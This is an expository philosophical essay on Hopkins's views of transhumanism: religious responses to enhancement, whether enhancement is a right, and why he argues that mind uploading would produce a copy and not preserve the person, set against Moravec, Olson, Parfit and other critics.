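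Hopkins predicted that religious people would be among the loudest in calling for bans on enhancement, and that a ban would create an underground market. He also said that believers would deny that transhumanists were capable of "approaching genuine transcendence". Campbell and Walker quote the phrase from that sentence, but read him as suggesting that believers who reject transhumanism may cut themselves off from approaching it.

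Hopkins thought some believers might see technology as part of the way God perfects creation, a view he called attractive but very much in the minority. The Mormon Transhumanist Association now holds a similar view. According to Horváth and Lovász, its members see themselves as creating the universe together with God.

Hopkins sees the deeper division as between people who treat nature as a standard for how things should be and people who treat it as merely how things are at present. He puts some Roman Catholics and atheist environmentalists in the first group, and expects liberal Protestants and Buddhists to be more sympathetic to the second. He had earlier applied the same suspicion of appeals to nature to ventilators and sex differences. The division does not cover all critics of enhancement, however, since a person can oppose a treatment because it is dangerous, or because only the rich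 could afford it, without treating nature as a guide.

### A right to enhancement

Transhumanists who fear a ban often say that enhancement is a fundamental right, meaning a moral claim that exists whatever the law says. Such a right would at least forbid governments to make enhancement a crime. Hopkins (2008), in *Is enhancement worthy of being a right?*, is sympathetic to the aim but critical of the usual argument for it. People now claim rights to almost anything they want, he complains, and there is no agreed way to detect which rights are real. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights includes paid vacations, and the bioethicist Daniel Callahan opposed human cloning by asserting a right to a unique genetic identity. The longer the list grows, the less force each claim has, so advocates need to show that enhancement deserves a place on it. Hopkins's own case runs roughly as follows:

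1. Anyone who claims a right to enhancement has to explain why enhancement is worth protecting.
2. The usual appeal is to autonomy, understood as the freedom to do anything that does not harm others.
3. That freedom would equally protect self-mutilation or staying drunk all the time, so it does not explain what is good about enhancement.
4. Rights can instead protect basic interests, which are the things people need for a life worth having, such as health, knowledge, friendship and play.
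5. Some enhancements serve these interests. Life extension helps to preserve life, for example, and cognitive enhancement helps people gain knowledge.
6. These interests come from human nature, so people who pursue them through technology are not rejecting their humanity.
7. The best case for the right is therefore that enhancement serves worthwhile human ends.

Hopkins says that older philosophers had a reason to value autonomy. John Stuart Mill, for instance, thought that a rational person is usually the best judge of how to live. But Hopkins dislikes the modern version of autonomy, which he compares to a teenager's demand to stay out late. He also borrows Plato's warning that people who value freedom only for its own sake will end up with disorder, and then with a tyrant who promises to end it.

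Hopkins is right that autonomy does not explain why enhancement is good, but people can have a right to do something without showing that it is good. Free speech protects gossip as well as science, partly because most people do not want officials deciding which conversations are worthwhile. If the right to enhancement covered only noble purposes, someone would have to decide which purposes qualify, and Hopkins does not say who. An advocate could appeal to people's interests to explain why enhancement matters, and to autonomy to explain why the state should leave the choice to individuals.

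The fifth step also proves less than Hopkins needs. Health and knowledge are basic interests, but that doesn't give people a right to unlimited amounts of them. Many people already live good lives with ordinary memories. A critic could accept a right to dementia treatment but deny a right to a memory ten times better than anyone's today.

In the sixth step Hopkins appeals to natural law, the tradition that bases morality on human nature, although in 2005 he had described transhumanism as opposed to natural law ethics. He now argues that transhumanists and natural lawyers both believe in a biological human nature and value life, health and knowledge. For support he cites the Christian thinkers Boethius and Thomas Aquinas, who taught that humans desire a happiness greater than their present bodies allow. Hopkins's two positions are compatible if transhumanists accept the natural lawyers' goals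 but not their limits on how people may pursue them. A Catholic natural lawyer would reply that the limits matter as much as the goals, and that Aquinas expected complete happiness to come from God.

Hopkins ends by warning fellow supporters of enhancement that people who want it only for power and endless entertainment are trying to be "less than human but just for a really, really, really long time". This repeats his objection to low transhumanism, but here he makes it a condition on the right to enhancement.

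He returned to the question of worthwhile ends in "A Moral Vision for Transhumanism", a five-page essay published in the Journal of Evolution and Technology in September 2008. As Marsen (2008) summarizes it in *Becoming More Than Human*, people use minds that evolved for this life to imagine better ones, so "we can long for what we are not actually any good at". A life without struggle might be an example. People could change their evolved nature to suit such a life, or keep that nature and strengthen it, becoming what Hopkins calls "superprimates".

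The choice creates a difficulty for his argument about rights, which depends on interests that come from human nature. Superprimates would still have those interests, but a being that had changed more deeply might no longer need friendship or play, and the reasons that justified its first enhancements might not apply to it. The argument therefore most clearly supports people who remain recognizably human, although Hopkins sympathizes with those who want to become something more.

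## Why Hopkins says mind uploading will not work

Uploading would be one of the most radical ways to become more than human, and Hopkins would like it to work. In 2005 he compared it to the religious hope of heaven, but by 2010 he had concluded that nobody could be uploaded by having their brain scanned. He argued this in a ten-minute talk that June at the H+ Summit, a transhumanist conference at Harvard University, and in a 2012 paper in the International Journal of Machine Consciousness, "Why Uploading Will Not Work, or, the Ghosts Haunting Transhumanism".

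Hopkins spoke as a transhumanist. The physicist Mark Gubrud, who previewed the talk on the blog Futurisms, reported that Hopkins shared the audience's aspirations and "would love to be uploaded". David Pearce, a co-founder of the World Transhumanist Association, also had doubts and was due to argue at the same meeting that uploading involves "some fairly radical metaphysical assumptions".

In the paper's abstract, which appears in Fight Aging!'s *Mind Uploading at the International Journal of Machine Consciousness*, Hopkins allows that the technology may be feasible. He denies that the person whose brain was scanned would live on in the computer. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, separates whether an upload would be conscious from whether it would be the same person, and Hopkins's argument concerns only the second question. The New Atlantis (2010), which called his talk easily the best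 of the conference so far, complained that "uploading won't work" sounds like a denial that machines could be conscious, when he supposes in his argument that they could.

### From metaphor to copy

Hopkins starts with the way people talk about uploading. They describe the mind as being in the brain, as something that can move into a computer, and as a thing that either could contain. The philosopher John Danaher, who analyzed the paper in 2014 in a post for IEET, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, counts seven examples of this language in it. One defines uploading as "the transfer of the brain's mind pattern onto a different substrate". Hopkins's argument then runs roughly as follows:

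1. Transhumanists describe uploading as the transfer of a mind from a brain to a computer.
2. This treats the mind as an object that is located in the brain but could exist somewhere else.
3. Most transhumanists are materialists, and materialism allows no such object. A mind is something that a brain does, or a way in which its matter is organized.
4. A scan therefore cannot take the mind out of the brain. It only provides the information that technicians need to build a second system like the first.
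5. The second system might be exactly similar to the original, but exact similarity is not numerical identity. The copy is made of different matter and has a different history.
6. Scanning therefore transfers nobody, and if it destroys the brain, the person dies.
7. Transhumanists who expect to survive are unwittingly treating the mind as "the functional equivalent of a soul".

Hopkins's argument about copying does not depend on his argument about language. If a scan produces only a copy, it does so however people describe it. Careless language doesn't show that uploading would fail, either. People say they have moved a photograph from a phone to a laptop when the devices have really copied it and deleted the original, and they can say this without believing that photographs have souls. "Moved" does no harm there because people only want the picture, and any copy will do. Hopkins needs to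 show that a copy of a person is not enough in the same way.

Hopkins thinks transhumanists inherited their language from religion. According to *The New Atlantis*, they more likely got it from computer science, which separates programs from the machines that run them. That is plausible for people who already think of the brain as a computer. The language is still common. In *Divergent philosophical commitments in neuroscience*, Navarro-Peña, Arrondo and colleagues (2026) asked neuroscientists whether their field would achieve uploading, which they defined as the point at which mental activity "can be transferred to a synthetic device".

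### A scan that leaves the original alive

To show that people are different, Hopkins used a case in his talk in which the original survives the scan. You are sitting in a room while a man holds a gun to your head. He says he is going to shoot you, but will first copy your mind into the next room. You would be unsettled, but you might expect to fall asleep in one room and wake up in the other. Then he says he was joking and will not shoot you, though he has made the copy.

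You are still in your chair, so the person next door is not you. But your relation to that person is the same as it was a moment ago, when you hoped to wake up there, except that the gun is gone. Hopkins infers that the copy would not have been you even if the man had fired. It is easy to imagine a journey from an original to its copy when one disappears just as the other appears, but harder when the gunman changes his mind and the original is still there.

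The case assumes that whether the person next door is you cannot depend on what the gunman does in your room. In *Is Mind-Uploading Possible?*, Brown (2024) defends the closest-continuer view, on which it can. On this view, you are whichever later person is most closely connected to you, provided the connection is close enough. You are therefore the person in the chair if the gunman spares you, and the copy if he shoots. This gives the answers uploaders want, but it also implies that shooting you could make the copy you.

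In *The Central Dogma of Transhumanism*, Olson argues that a stricter rule, under which a person survives only if there is a single successor, has a worse result. A painless scan that left your brain intact would kill you, because there would be two successors. Martians could be scanning you now, and you might cease to exist mid-sentence without anyone noticing.

Olson also imagines that two societies have the same scan of the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's brain. The British society wants a replica to question about his work, because its members think that Wittgenstein himself has suffered enough for philosophy. The Austrian society wants the man himself, to attract foreign visitors. Both societies would have to do the same thing with the scan. If uploading preserves people, there is no difference between bringing Wittgenstein back and creating someone new who is just like him. Hopkins's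 answer is that both societies would get a replica.

### Replacing the brain bit by bit

The gunman's copy appears all at once in another room, and some transhumanists hope to avoid the problem by replacing a brain gradually. In *Dualism Through Reductionism*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1986) imagines a robot surgeon operating on a conscious patient. The surgeon simulates a clump of about 100 neurons on a nearby computer and gives the patient a button that switches between the neurons and the simulation. Once the patient is satisfied that there is no difference, the surgeon removes the clump and starts on the next. Eventually the skull is empty, and the patient is running on the computer without having lost their train of thought.

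This is a harder case for Hopkins because there is never a second person to compare with the first. He says that a copy is made of different matter and has a different history. But people normally replace much of their matter during their lives, and the patient's history seems to continue throughout the operation.

Gubrud replies that the patient's failure to notice anything proves little, because someone killed instantly by a bomb doesn't notice anything either. But Moravec's patient stays awake and can talk to the surgeon the whole time. Anyone who thinks the patient has died has to say when it happened or explain how a person could die gradually while feeling perfectly well.

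In *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, Wiley and Koene (2015) cite Hopkins and argue that if gradual replacement preserves a person, so does scanning. They suppose that both methods produce the same artificial brain, down to the last atom. They imagine an intermediate operation in which tiny devices replace all the neurons at once. It differs from scanning only in where the new brain forms, and from gradual replacement only in speed. If neither location nor speed affects whether a person survives, then either both methods preserve the person or neither does.

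But the speed of replacement may matter. A ship can survive if its owner replaces the planks one at a time over many years, but if the owner burns it and builds another from new timber the same afternoon, most people would call the result a new ship. Hopkins could accept that Moravec's patient survives while denying that a scanned person does. He could even describe the operation in materialist terms, as rebuilding a brain rather than moving a mind out of it.

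That would be a limited concession, because Moravec also wants uploaded people to keep backups of themselves on tape and travel to distant machines by laser. Both involve copying, so Hopkins's argument would apply again.

### A person as a message

Moravec would also accept an instant scan in place of the slow operation, because he believes in pattern identity. On this view, a person is the pattern and process in the head and body, and "the rest is mere jelly". He compares a person to the message "I am not jelly". There is only one message, however many books it is printed in, and it exists until the last copy is gone.

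Two new copies of a person are therefore still one person. If someone destroys one of them immediately, the person survives in the other. But if the copies live apart for a year first, they become different people, and killing either is murder. On this view, you have little to fear from Hopkins's gunman if he shoots soon after the copying. Moravec calls the instinct to resist in such situations an evolutionary hangover from a time when everyone had only one copy.

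In his talk, Hopkins answered that a pattern is a way of organizing matter, not an object that anyone can take out of the brain and move. Technicians who organize other matter in the same way have made a second thing with the same organization.

This is a good reply to the claim that a pattern travels, which Moravec makes when he describes his own pattern passing through a transmitting beam. It is less effective against the comparison with a message, because a message doesn't have to leave one book to be in another. Moravec's main difficulty is with the logic of identity. Olson points out that if someone is uploaded twice and is the same person as each copy, then the two copies must be the same person as each other. But one copy can be asleep while the other is awake, so they can't be the same person.

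### Does uploading require a soul?

Danaher concentrates on Hopkins's charge of dualism, which he illustrates with tennis. A player can move a ball across a court only because the ball is not the court. If the mind is the brain, it is hard to see how anyone could move it elsewhere. Danaher suspects that many transhumanists are not materialists, but this does little to weaken Hopkins's argument, since Hopkins is accusing the materialists among them of inconsistency.

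A more serious problem is that many materialists are functionalists, who think a mind depends on how the parts of a system work together, not on what they are made of. They can believe that a computer could have a mind and still not believe in souls. But materialists do not have to be functionalists. In a survey by Navarro-Peña and colleagues, about 64% of the neuroscientists who responded agreed that all mental activity is reducible to the functioning of the brain, but only 35% agreed that a human being is a set of functions that different physical materials could carry out. Fewer than 2% of the researchers invited took part, so these figures may not represent the whole field.

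Danaher also considers the reply that "transfer" is only a figure of speech. Hopkins had anticipated it, answering that uploaders promise to get "a specific, intact mind" into the computer, rather than just any mind, since this is what would make them immortal. Danaher sees some merit in this answer but suggests that a mind might be like a gene, which biologists can regard as the same piece of information in many bodies. This comparison may not reassure someone facing a destructive scan, because a gene can last for millions of years while every molecule that carries it breaks down, and the person may identify more with the molecules than with the gene.

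Torres (2010), in *Why “Why Transhumanism Won’t Work” Won’t Work*, a reply to Gubrud that first appeared under the name Philippe Verdoux, defends the appeal to patterns with the example of a letter H made of red dots. If blue dots replace the red ones, the H is still there, and nobody has added anything non-physical. Torres nevertheless believes that a person's survival requires continuity in space and time as well as in pattern, and that an upload of Torres would be conscious but would not be Torres. Torres therefore reaches the same conclusion as Hopkins without accusing supporters of uploading of believing in souls.

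Torres also objects that transhumanism does not need uploading. Borrowing a comparison from Kyle Munkittrick, Torres says that giving up on transhumanism because uploading fails would be like giving up on curing cancer because cold fusion is impossible. This is a fair reply to Gubrud, who called transhumanism "uploading writ large", but it does not apply to Hopkins, who remained a transhumanist. People could pursue the wisdom and moral improvement of his high transhumanism without being uploaded.

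Gubrud answered that the dots form an H only for someone who can read them, and asked who the reader would be in a brain. In *My Brain, My Mind, and I*, published in the same journal issue as Hopkins's paper, Hauskeller (2012) similarly objects to comparing minds with books. He argues that a story needs a reader, and that two readers absorbed in the same page are still two people. He is more skeptical than Hopkins because he also doubts that an exact functional copy of a brain would have the same experiences as the original, or any at all.

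Hopkins's claim that the dualism is unwitting does not fit Moravec, who used the word "dualism" in his essay's title and wrote that pattern identity has "clear dualistic implications". By this he mostly means that a program is independent of any particular machine, which a materialist can accept. By the end of the essay, though, he wonders whether a person needs hardware at all or could exist as pure mathematics, an idea close to the ghosts in Hopkins's title.

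*A Deflationary Account of Information in Terms of Probability* (2025) makes a related criticism, that people now think of information as invisible, eternal and able to pass from one physical medium to another, much as theologians once thought of the soul. The likeness is suggestive but proves little, because numbers are also invisible and eternal.

### Gubrud's earlier version

Gubrud said that the argument was not new. He had presented a paper, *Bursting the Balloon*, at a transhumanist conference in 2003, arguing that defenders of uploading use words such as "pattern" and "essence" as substitutes for "soul". After seeing Hopkins's slides, he wrote that their basic argument was the same.

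He is right about the overlap, but the idea wasn't new in 2003 either. James Hughes, a past president of the World Transhumanist Association, accused him of shooting a dead horse. Moravec had responded in 1986 to the objection that a copy would be a "self-deluded imposter".

The two critics also disagree about identity. Hopkins thinks it is a fact that the copy is someone else, while Gubrud thinks identity exists only in the mind of whoever does the identifying. If Gubrud is right, Moravec is wrong to say that an upload really is the original, but Hopkins has no deeper fact to support his view that it isn't. An upload's friends could identify it with the person they knew, and would be mistaken only if they thought they had discovered a fact about its identity.

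### What counts as survival

The central disagreement is over whether survival requires numerical identity or whether continuity of pattern is enough. As *Digital Doppelgängers and Lifespan Extension* explains, the philosopher Derek Parfit argued that Relation R matters, rather than identity. Relation R is a set of links between someone's memories, personality, beliefs and desires now and those of a later individual. Where it holds, people have reason to care about the later individual as a continuation of themselves. Someone who agrees with Parfit could accept that the upload is a different person and deny that this is bad.

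Mark Walker (2011), in *Personal Identity and Uploading*, takes an intermediate position by distinguishing types from tokens. A novel is a type, and each printed copy of it is a token. Walker thinks both matter to personal identity. Uploading saves only the type, but he argues that a person may have good reason to think that preserving the type is worth losing the token. Goldwater, in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, argues that uploading is possible only if a mind is an abstract object, in which case a person could have many instances, just as a book can have many copies.

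Wiley and Koene separate survival from identity in another way. They note that an eighty-year-old man may share nothing psychologically with the child he was, yet nobody thinks the child died. This example does not support the case for uploading, because the old man and the child are numerically identical. People can change a great deal without becoming somebody else, and Hopkins does not say that they must stay exactly the same to survive.

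The right standard depends partly on what someone wants from uploading. A scientist who wants to see a project finished, or a parent who wants someone to look after the children, might be satisfied with a good copy. A person who is afraid of dying usually wants to keep having experiences, and in the gunman's case the person in the chair has none of the experiences of the person next door. Hopkins argues convincingly that uploading would not fulfil that hope, but he still has to explain to someone like Parfit why a person should care so much about it.

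Hopkins later wrote the chapter "A Salvation Paradox for Transhumanism: Saving You versus Saving You" for the collection *Religion and Transhumanism: The Unknown Future of Human Enhancement*. The table of contents at Logos Bible Software lists it under soteriology, the part of theology that deals with salvation. The title suggests that a technology might save "you" in one sense but not in another. This could apply to uploading, but it could also apply to enhancement that changes someone beyond recognition.

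Building an upload would probably not settle the dispute. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey of people who work on preserving the dead or dying for possible revival, asked whether emulating someone's brain could count as reviving them. One respondent pointed out that a faithful emulation of someone enthusiastic about uploading would be enthusiastic too. Hopkins and Moravec would both expect such an upload to say it had survived, so its saying so could not show which of them was right.
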